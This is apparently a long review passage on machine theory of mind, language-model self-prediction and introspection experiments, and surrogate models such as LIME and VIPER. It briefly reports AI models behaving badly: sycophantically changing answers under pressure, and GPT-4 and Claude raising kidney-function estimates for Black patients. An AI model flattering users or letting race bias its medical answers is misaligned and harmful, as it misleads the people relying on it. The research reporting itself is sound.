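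SOM and ToMnet differ most on false beliefs. In one version of the grid world, the objects sometimes swapped places while the agent was too far away to see, and the agent kept heading for the old location. ToMnet received the whole board as input, yet it predicted this mistake even when its training data contained no swaps, though it slightly overestimated the effect of distant swaps. SOM in its original form would enter the true board into $f_{other}$ and predict that the agent would walk to the new location. Three-year-olds make the same error when asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate. To avoid it, SOM would need an added model of what the other agent can see.

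But ToMnet needs training data on other agents, and *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists the amount it needs as a limitation. SOM needs no record of other agents before the game starts. ToMnet also predicts best for the kinds of agent it was trained on. In its simplest test, where agents acted at random according to fixed probabilities, its predictions were worse when new agents came from a different population than the training agents. Unlike SOM, ToMnet only watched the agents it was predicting and did not play alongside them.

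### Three families of agent modelling

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) sorts the field's methods into seven groups, three of which help show where SOM fits.

Policy reconstruction builds a model of the other agent's policy from its observed actions. The classic example, from 1951, is fictitious play, which counts how often an opponent has chosen each action and uses those frequencies to predict its next one. More elaborate versions also use the recent history of the game. These methods can represent almost any behaviour, including bad habits, but they may need many observations, and simple counts don't cover situations that haven't come up.

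Type-based reasoning starts with a list of complete candidate policies, or types, and works out which one fits. After an action $a$ and a history $H$, the probability of type $k$ becomes

$$P(k \mid H, a) \propto P(k \mid H)\, \pi_k(a \mid H)$$

If the right type is on the list, a few observations can be enough. An agent can also do well with a type that is only similar to the true one, as Albrecht and Stone report from experiments in a grid world where agents chase a target.

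SOM is very close to a type-based method in which every type is the agent itself with a different goal. Albrecht and Stone point out that the probabilities in such methods can't show that the whole list of types is wrong, and SOM shares this weakness. Its goals' probabilities always add up to 100%, so some goal will rank highest even if none of them describes the partner. The agent should therefore also check the loss. In the example, blue gave the three observed moves probabilities of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.45, which is a decent fit. If the best available goal keeps giving the partner's moves a probability of 0.05, the agent has good reason to doubt that its own policy is a suitable simulator.

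Recursive reasoning also simulates the other agent's predictions. Agent A works out what B will do given what B expects A to do, and so on down to a fixed depth. This normally assumes that both agents choose the best action given their beliefs, so it too can mispredict a partner that makes mistakes. The extra depth may not help much. Albrecht and Stone cite one study that fitted human play with an average of about 1.5 levels of reasoning, and others in which artificial agents gained little from going deeper than two.

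### When agents learn to model partners without a dedicated module

SOM and ToMnet both contain a component designed for modelling other agents. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent without such a component to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and they rewarded it only for progress with the soup. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve, and at every step the agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did.

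The researchers then trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than a control trained on random data. They improved as the game went on, so the agent was storing information it had picked up about its partner. The agent also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. When a partner switched halfway through from being good at the first job to being good at the second, soup production recovered.

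Probes found much less of this information in agents that met the same variety of partners but couldn't assign them jobs. They did worse on these agents than on agents that had trained with only one partner. So variety alone was not enough in this game. The network learned to track its partner's abilities well when it could use the information.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, and the changes in job assignment suggest that the agent also uses it. But this information is only about speed at two jobs in one game, which is much less than a model of another agent's decisions. The test partners weren't entirely new either, because two of the five test speeds had also appeared in training. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an agent needs a SOM-style simulator to adapt to partners whose abilities differ from its own.

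### Unfamiliar partners

The 2018 experiments don't show how well SOM would work with a partner from a different laboratory or with different training, and there is reason to expect problems. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents won every game with their training partners but none with new ones. This isn't universal, since the same paper found that, in its own test environment, plain training generalised about as well as training with rotating teammates. But an agent that plays badly with strangers because it learned private conventions will also simulate them badly, because it will expect them to follow those conventions.

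Several recent systems drop the assumption of one policy per goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives a robot a "policy bank" for each goal, containing several realistic ways a person might pursue it. An unusual route to the red coin can then count as evidence that the person's goal is red, if the bank contains that route. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) varies style and skill separately. Its agents train with 16 partners, some of which play less well because they were taken from partway through training, and are then tested with 16 new ones.

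*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) found that agents trained with a wide range of partners, many of them ineffective or uncooperative, received less reward to learn from and became less skilled at the task itself than another agent in the comparison.

Watching may also be too slow if the partner's behaviour depends on what the agent does. The agent in *ConventionPlay* (2026) tests its partner by trying a more valuable way of coordinating and seeing whether the partner follows. This helps with partners that adapt, but with partners that hardly adapt, the agent performs up to about 5% worse than the leading alternatives because it can't tell the two kinds apart at first.

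An agent's own policy may be most useful for prediction before the agent has any evidence about its partner. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes the principle that a machine without evidence should use its own thinking process to simulate others. The machine then needs a rule for when to stop. The agent in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) keeps many candidate models of its opponent, relies on them when their predictions agree, and falls back towards a fixed default when they don't. An agent could use the same rule to move from self-simulation to a learned model, but candidates that share a wrong assumption can all make the same wrong forecast. The agent should therefore also check how well each model has predicted the partner's moves so far, and stop simulating with its own policy once a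 learned model predicts them better.

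## Whether a language model predicts itself better than another model can

If simulation works because two systems share a decision mechanism, a language model should be its own best simulator. But predicting its own answer to a question requires more than being able to answer it, because the model has to simulate itself off-line and then report something about the result.

Researchers test this by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of another model that has been given data on that behaviour. If the first model predicts more accurately, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that it can use but an outside observer with the same behavioural data cannot.

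### The cross-prediction test

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained two language models, M1 and M2, to predict M1's behaviour. Both learned from the same kind of records of that behaviour. If the records contain all the useful information, M2 should predict M1's behaviour about as well as M1 does, or better if M2 is the more capable model.

Each question concerns a hypothetical prompt, such as a request to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". The researchers ask for a property of the completion, such as its second character. If M1 would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They don't ask for the completion itself, because a model could produce it by just completing the sentence. In other questions, they ask whether M1's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models must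 answer immediately, without written reasoning.

The test has four steps:

1. Record a model's answers to many prompts and extract the properties.
2. Fine-tune the model (train it further) on 30,000 questions and answers about itself. The result is M1.
3. Record M1's behaviour, which the fine-tuning has changed slightly, and fine-tune M2 on the same number and mix of examples.
4. Ask both about M1's behaviour on kinds of prompt that neither has practised on, and check the predictions by running M1.

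Binder and colleagues ran the test in both directions:

| Target (M1) | M1's accuracy about itself | Outsider (M2) | M2's accuracy about M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |

If GPT-4o had just been better at such questions, it would have been more accurate in both comparisons. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models predicted it, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. The ability depended on training. Before training, GPT-4o was right about itself 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always giving the most common answer to each type of question. More data didn't allow an outside model to catch up. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

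M1 also became better at estimating the probabilities of its possible answers, although its training data gave only its most likely answer to each prompt. Suppose a model asked for an animal would write "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect predictor of the second character would give "a" a probability of 70% and "e" 30%. On questions like this, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the outsider's error was 21.3. The improvement was smaller for other properties of Llama's answers.

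In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a GPT-4o that had already learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed its behaviour but included no questions about hypothetical prompts. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

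The models failed at predicting properties of their own long responses. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. The training also didn't help them with tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training tasks, such as coordinating with a copy of themselves.

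Self-prediction also had no advantage on sycophancy, a behaviour that matters more in practice than second characters. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. Guessing would give 50%.

### Answering the question silently

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by simulating themselves. Earlier layers of the network would compute "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u". This is off-line simulation of oneself, as in Gordon's burglar example. It would also explain the pattern of failures, since a network can plausibly compute one word internally but not a whole film review.

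One objection is that a model that simulates itself isn't introspecting, because it only answers the question as usual without outputting the answer. The researchers reply with their definition of introspection, which leaves open how a model gets a fact about itself and excludes only facts that it could derive from its training data. M1's response to a new prompt isn't in that data, so M1 still gains knowledge that M2 lacks when it computes the response silently. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also counts self-simulation as privileged access, but for introspection it separately requires the model to perform a computation about its own computation.

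The reply works for predicting outputs but not for explaining them, because a model can compute "Fuji" and report its second letter, "u", without any information about why it would write "Fuji". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It attributes a model's advantage in predicting itself to access to its own learned abstractions, and doesn't treat that advantage as proof that models are aware of how they process anything.

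The wording of the questions is also a problem. M2 learned from prompts that began "Suppose you were asked", although the correct answers described another model. GPT-4o therefore had to learn that "you" meant Llama. If it kept simulating itself, it would be right only when the two models agreed. If they agreed on 30 prompts in 100, it would score 30% no matter how many records it had seen.

Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this, and say that early experiments supported this expectation. The sycophancy result also supports it, because GPT-4o learned to predict Llama well there. But it may be easier to learn that Llama often gives in to pressure than to learn the second letter of whatever Llama would write. Naming the target in the test would settle the question.

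Even if M2 understands the wording, M1 might predict itself better than M2 does without having any special access to itself. Both models might simulate M1 by running their own decision mechanisms, and M1 would be more accurate because its mechanism is the one that produces the behavior being predicted. In that case, a model nearly identical to M1 should predict M1 almost as well as M1 does.

### Similar models explain each other well

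Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the competition from a model's outputs to its internals. Their *privileged access hypothesis* is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will be more accurate than other models trained to explain them. They tested it on three kinds of fact about a target:

- Feature descriptions: what kind of text activates a particular direction in the target's activations. The answer might be "city names".
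- Activation patching: what happens to the output if someone replaces some of the target's activations with those from another input. For example, the target processes "Paris is the capital of" with some activations from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to predict whether the answer changes to Italy.
- Input ablation: whether the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint, and what the new answer would be.

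The correct descriptions came from existing interpretability tools, and the other answers came from experiments on the target. The target stayed fixed, so a model that "explains itself" here is a fine-tuned copy explaining the original.

When Qwen3-8B was the target, a copy of it predicted the outcome of activation patching exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was larger for input ablation, at 83.4% to 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0% on activation patching and 8.9% on input ablation, so sharing the target's mechanism was of little use until the model had learned to report on it.

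The result for hints seems to conflict with the sycophancy result of Binder and colleagues, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no self-advantage in a cross-training test. One difference is that Li and colleagues' explainer had to give the new answer, which a copy can find by silently answering the question without the hint. This can't fully explain the conflict, because Qwen's copy was also better at predicting whether the answer would change at all, scoring 87.0 against Llama's 70.5 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

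These two experiments compare a copy with a model from a different family, so they can't separate self-access from similarity. The experiment on feature descriptions can, because it includes close relatives of the target, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Explainer | Score on unseen features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
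| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained further to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting map | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Nearest labelled feature, no explainer | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The first column gives another language model's rating of how closely each description matched a reference label. The second column gives results from a test on the target's complete activations, which none of the explainers had been trained on. The score is the correlation, times 100, between the real activations and those that a simulator predicted from the description.

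The copy has no advantage over Llama-3-8B in either column, but it beats Qwen by six points on features and nearly 29 on whole activations. A larger model isn't necessarily a better explainer, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the smaller Llama models.

The two rows for the 70B model are the best evidence that similarity itself matters, because they use the same explainer and target and differ only in the starting alignment. The 70B model needs a linear map to convert the target's activations into its own format. Starting from a map that already aligned the two models raised the scores from 63.9 to 74.1 and from 12.6 to 33.8.

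Similarity also reduces the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

But the explainer most similar to the target doesn't always score highest. When Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B as the target, a copy of it scored 43.5 on features, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Presumably, the instruction-trained Gemma was better at writing descriptions, and this outweighed its small differences from the target.

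To simulate a model, it is therefore better to use a closely related model than a larger unrelated one, and a capable related model than an exact copy that does the task badly. This advice is strongest for work on activations. Qwen had to interpret vectors from a different network, and on whole activations it did worse than looking up the nearest labelled feature. It may have failed to translate the vectors, a step that a simulator working only with text doesn't need.

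### Tests that control for similarity

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested the similarity explanation without using activations. They compared 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins, trained the same way from different random starting points.

The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't. A language model's real preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ comes from the probabilities it gives them:

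$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Its stated preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, comes from asking it a question such as which of the two is better English, and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. For every pair of models, the team then computed $r_{AB}$, the correlation between the preferences that model $A$ stated and the real preferences of model $B$. In its simplest form, their test fits

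$$r_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{Sim}(A,B) + \beta_2\,\mathbf{1}[A=B]$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}(A,B)$ is the correlation between the two models' real preferences and the last term applies only when $A$ and $B$ are the same model. Similarity alone would make $\beta_1$ positive. Privileged access would make $\beta_2$ positive as well.

In the first experiment, a model's stated preferences matched another model's real preferences better when the two models were more similar, but being the same model had no extra effect. A model's stated preferences matched its twin's real preferences about as well as its own. After the correction for similarity, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, had the same result. This held even for nonsense sentences, where the models couldn't agree just because they all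 knew the right answer.

This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because the 21 models had no training in self-prediction, and GPT-4o and Llama also did badly before they were trained. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's stated and actual preferences never exceeded 0.25, so any self-advantage would have been hard to detect. But the criticism of the earlier test is sound, because none of the other models in it was a near-twin of the target. When Li and colleagues later trained a near-twin to describe features, it did as well as the target's copy.

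The debate continued over *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan had a model write a sentence and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a lightweight form of introspection if the temperature had caused that answer.

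*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to showing a patient the thermometer and asking whether he has a fever. He may answer correctly, but so could anyone else who saw it. The paper counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

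In June 2025, researchers tested four GPT and Gemini models. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when it asked for a factual one they reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. All the accuracies were at about chance level, so this is weak evidence about privileged access in general. Temperature is also hard for a model to report, because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. The network can detect it only from the words that came out, which another model can also read.

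Their definition creates a problem for self-simulation, because anyone who can run M1 can give it the sentence about the mountain and look at the second letter, using about as much computation as asking M1 to predict it. Binder and colleagues accept that this is the easier way to find out. M1 therefore has an advantage only over outsiders who have records but can't run it. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the cross-prediction result as evidence of privileged self-access.

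In newer work on broader behaviour, another model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. When a model was given its own measured history, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with its real behaviour. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of the same histories and reached 0.28.

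Other tests do find an advantage for the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, finds that a model's own explanations help others predict it more than another model's explanations do. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, and training is evidently one of those conditions.

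### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

When a model's behaviour changes, its predictions about itself will adjust if it makes them by running the mechanism that produces the behaviour, but they will be wrong if it relies on memorised facts. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to study what self-explanation training teaches.

Qwen3-8B was trained to answer questions about how its answer would change if part of a prompt were removed. Suppose the original model answers A when the prompt contains the hint "A" and B when it doesn't. The training label is then that the answer would change to B. Training on many such labels also changes the model's behavior, and afterwards it might answer B with or without the hint. If the trained model then reports that removing the hint would change nothing, its report is correct but doesn't match the training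 label.

To limit these side effects, Guo and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the labelled explanation $e$ to question $q$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises it when its probabilities for ordinary answers, $p$, move away from the original model's, $p_0$.

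The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. Where the model's new behaviour conflicted with the old labels, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that depended on whether a story was in the first person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. Without the penalty, the model drifted further and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

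Qwen could also learn to explain itself from another model's explanations. The correct explanations for Qwen and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agree in only 53% of cases. The team trained Qwen entirely on Llama's explanations while keeping its behaviour close to the original Qwen's. The trained model still explained its own current behaviour better than it explained the behaviour of Llama or the original Qwen, although using Llama's explanations lowered its accuracy about itself from 88% to 69%. If it had merely learned the explanations it was trained on, it would have described Llama's behaviour instead of its own.

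Coupling also extended to behaviour that the explanations had never covered. The team taught a model to answer questions made of invented words but gave it no explanations of those answers. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of the questions. Another model, which had the same explanation training but had never seen the invented questions, predicted these answers only at chance level.

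If the model predicts its answers by running the mechanism that produces them, changes inside that mechanism should affect both the prediction and the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this by patching activations at many positions in the network and measuring the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty, which showed no coupling. Some correlation is unsurprising, since the question about the hint contains the whole original prompt. But the difference between the two models is better evidence of self-simulation than any accuracy score, because it suggests that coupling makes the explanation depend more on the computation behind the answer.

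However, each model trained on only one kind of question, and the conditions for coupling remain uncertain. Guo and colleagues think coupling requires the labels to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour throughout training. When they randomly corrupted the labels, coupling appeared with about 70% of labels matching the current model's behaviour, but not with 60%. But an experiment with different learning rates gave evidence against this account, so other factors probably matter.

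### Tracking others' knowledge but not one's own

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) found that, in a text-based game, language models were worse at modelling themselves than at modelling others. If models predict other agents by simulating themselves, as Self Other-Modeling agents do, one might expect them to model themselves at least as well as they model others.

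The tested model plays with a teammate against two opponents. A scenario describes players entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers, and players outside the room can't see what happens inside. The model is then told which player will have to name the contents of a container. It can pass, or it can tell or ask a player something, which loses half a point. A correct answer earns the answering player's team one point.

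If the teammate has to answer and somebody swapped the object after the teammate left, the model should tell the teammate about the swap. If the model's own player has to answer and left while others stayed behind, the object may have changed without the player's knowledge, so the model should ask the teammate, who saw everything.

Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, the best recent models matched the people on the tasks about other players, but no model did notably better than chance on the task about its own knowledge. With written reasoning, some models reached human level on that task too.

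Two follow-up experiments, on models that had at least partly succeeded, help locate the failure. In one, the models read a list of what each player knew instead of the story. In the other, they read the usual story but answered direct questions about who knew what.

| Test, without written reasoning | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in the game | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Acting in the game, with a list of what each player knows | 91.9% | 98.1% |
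| Answering a direct question | 61.5% | 95.0% |

The models could follow the rules and choose sensible actions when they had the list. They mostly couldn't work out from the story that their own information might be out of date, though Gemini 3 Flash answered 77.5% of the direct questions about its own knowledge correctly.

This is evidence against one kind of self-simulation. If a model worked out what its teammate knows by imagining that it had left the room itself, the task should be easier when its own player really had left, because it wouldn't need to imagine anything. The results fit better with the models having learned a rule that people who leave a room miss what happens there, and applying it to other characters but not to "you". Stich and Nichols would call such a rule a theory. The models also make the reverse of the mistake that Wimmer's four-year-olds made about another child's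 knowledge.

The two tasks also differ in what the story tells the model. The story describes the swap that a teammate misses, but when the model's own player is outside, it leaves out whatever happens in the room, and the model has to infer that something might have happened. Models may be bad at considering events that nobody has described, rather than bad at modelling themselves. People managed both tasks, but this doesn't show which difficulty made the models fail.

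Ackerman's result also concerns what players know, not what they will decide. An agent can run its own policy from another player's position without recognising the gaps in its own knowledge. A SOM agent, for example, can infer its partner's goal without ever representing its own ignorance. So the result makes it less likely that models use self-simulation to work out what others know, but provides little evidence about whether they use it to predict decisions.

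A more direct test could adapt the behaviour-change experiment of Binder and colleagues. Someone could fine-tune a model to make an unusual choice in some situation, without mentioning other agents in the training data, and then ask it what another agent would do there. If the model predicts others' decisions by simulating itself, it should start to expect the same choice from them, whereas its predictions should stay the same if it uses a separate theory of how agents behave.

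## Training a simpler model to imitate the target

A copy of the target may predict it well, but the copy is as hard to understand as the original. Someone who also wants to know what drives the target's answers can train a simpler model to imitate it, and study that model instead. The simpler model is a *surrogate*, and researchers call this kind of training distillation. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
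2. Run the target on them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a simpler model, such as a formula or a decision tree, to the recorded pairs.
4. Measure how well the two agree on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, fitted surrogates to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They invented 20,000 patients by drawing an age, a sex, a race (Black or White) and a blood level of creatinine at random for each one. They then asked each language model how well the patient's kidneys were filtering blood, and fitted the answers to the type of formula that doctors use for this estimate:

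$$\text{eGFR} = \mu \cdot \min\left(\tfrac{Scr}{\alpha}, 1\right)^{\beta_1} \cdot \max\left(\tfrac{Scr}{\alpha}, 1\right)^{\beta_2} \cdot \gamma^{\text{Age}} \cdot \delta\,[\text{if female}] \cdot \varepsilon\,[\text{if Black}]$$

$Scr$ is the creatinine level and $\alpha$ is a fixed threshold for each sex. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so ordinary linear regression can find the remaining constants. One of these, $\varepsilon$, multiplies the estimate for Black patients. A 2009 medical equation set it at 1.159, which raised their estimates by about 16%, and doctors have since rejected that adjustment as unscientific. The surrogates' values of $\varepsilon$ were 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini.

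This is good evidence that race itself affected the answers of GPT-4 and Claude. Each patient's race was drawn independently of everything else, so $\varepsilon$ can't be an effect of age or creatinine. But the language models' own estimates clustered around certain values, while the surrogate formulas gave a smooth spread, so a formula's prediction of a single answer would miss this clustering.

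### Agreement with the target and accuracy at the task

For a target $\pi$ that chooses among a few actions, the usual measure of a surrogate $\hat\pi$ is the share of unseen inputs $D$ on which both choose the same one:

$$\text{Fidelity}(\hat\pi, \pi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(x) = \pi(x)]$$

Accuracy compares the surrogate's answers with the correct answers rather than with the target's answers, and it's easy to report one measure as though it were the other. In another experiment, Han and colleagues fitted a formula to GPT-4's estimates of heart disease risk and tested it on the medical records of 357,113 people in Britain. The formula ranked them by risk slightly better than a standard medical calculator did, scoring 0.736 against the calculator's 0.726, where guessing would score 0.5. This result shows that the formula predicts heart disease reasonably well, but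 it doesn't alone show how well the formula predicts GPT-4's estimates.

A surrogate can even be more accurate when it imitates its target less closely. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) studied image classifiers ("students") trained to imitate other image classifiers ("teachers"). In one experiment, adding artificial images to the training data made the student agree with its teacher more often but lowered the student's accuracy. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. A surrogate that corrects its target's mistakes fails to predict them, even though the same corrections would be welcome in a product.

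### LIME fits a linear model around one input

A text classifier may respond to thousands of words in combinations that no short formula could describe. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which describes the target's behaviour only on inputs similar to a chosen one. To explain how the target classified a review, LIME deletes words at random, runs the target on each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original.

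Formally, the explanation of input $x$ is the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the probability that the target gives for an altered version $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which words remain. $D$ measures the distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and for text it limits the number of words in the explanation.

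Take an invented classifier that gives the review "not bad" a probability of 0.80 of being positive. Let the distance be the number of deleted words, and choose $\sigma$ so that one deletion halves the weight, which makes the weight 1/16 after two. If each possible version appears once, the best linear fit is

$$g = -0.11 + 0.59\,[\text{not}] + 0.29\,[\text{bad}]$$

| Version | Target's probability | Weight | Surrogate's prediction |
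|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.76 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| no words | 0.50 | 1/16 | −0.11 |

The surrogate closely matches the target on the original review and is slightly less accurate after one deletion. For the empty review, it predicts a negative probability, which is impossible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a linear surrogate can output any real number, and that constraining its output to valid probabilities makes its weights harder to interpret.

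The positive weight on "bad" is correct here, because deleting that word from "not bad" makes the classifier's prediction less favourable. But a reader who concluded that "bad" generally makes predictions more favourable would be wrong about most reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter near one input but not in general, or the other way round. They add that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the target is highly non-linear even close to the input.

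"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on classifiers that people can read directly, so the features each one really used were known. The classifiers were trained to use at most ten features per input, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average. This is encouraging, but readable classifiers are presumably also the easiest to imitate.

They also tested whether the explanations help people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw only its predictions, ten trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

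LIME's explanations also depend on which altered versions of the input it happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty this adds.

### VIPER extracts a decision tree from an agent

Choosing the inputs is harder when the target is an agent, because each action affects which situation comes next. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted to turn neural networks that play games into decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions about the situation, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and the answers determine the action.

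The obvious approach is to record the network's games and fit a tree to them. But a good player rarely gets into bad positions, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one. When the tree makes a small mistake, it reaches a position that it has no data about, and there it's likely to make another. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, therefore lets the tree play and has the network label the positions that the tree reaches:

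1. Record games played by the network, and fit a first tree to them.
2. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each position.
3. Add these records to the earlier ones and fit a new tree.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, then keep the tree that performs best.

This much comes from an older algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. VIPER adds a weighting, because a wrong action matters far more in some positions than in others. It draws each position $s$ for training with a probability proportional to

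$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward that the network can expect from $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it first takes action $a$ and then plays as usual. The weight is thus the cost of the worst possible mistake. Suppose the ball is far away, and the three available moves lead to expected rewards of 10, 9.9 and 9.8. The weight is 0.2. If the ball is about to land and the wrong move loses the game, the rewards might be 10, 0 and 0, and the weight is 10. VIPER would draw the second position 50 times as often as the first.

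The weighting allows much smaller trees. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967.

However, a tree that earns the same reward as the network may still be a poor predictor of it. Bastani and colleagues give an example that amounts to a corridor with a large prize behind a door near the left end and a very slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A surrogate that always walks left matches the network at every step except the door, which it walks past, so it wins nothing. A surrogate that always walks right differs from the network at nearly every step but wins almost as much. VIPER's measure of loss is lower for the second surrogate. The second is the better choice if the tree is going to replace the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended, but the first is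 better for predicting the network's moves.

VIPER produces decision trees because software can check a tree's behaviour in every possible situation, which is rarely feasible for a neural network. For a simplified Pong, it produced a tree with only 31 nodes that played perfectly in testing. But the checking software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moved its paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't fail in that position, though it might have failed in others that nobody could search for. Because the tree and the network can behave differently, proving that the tree is safe doesn't prove that the network is.

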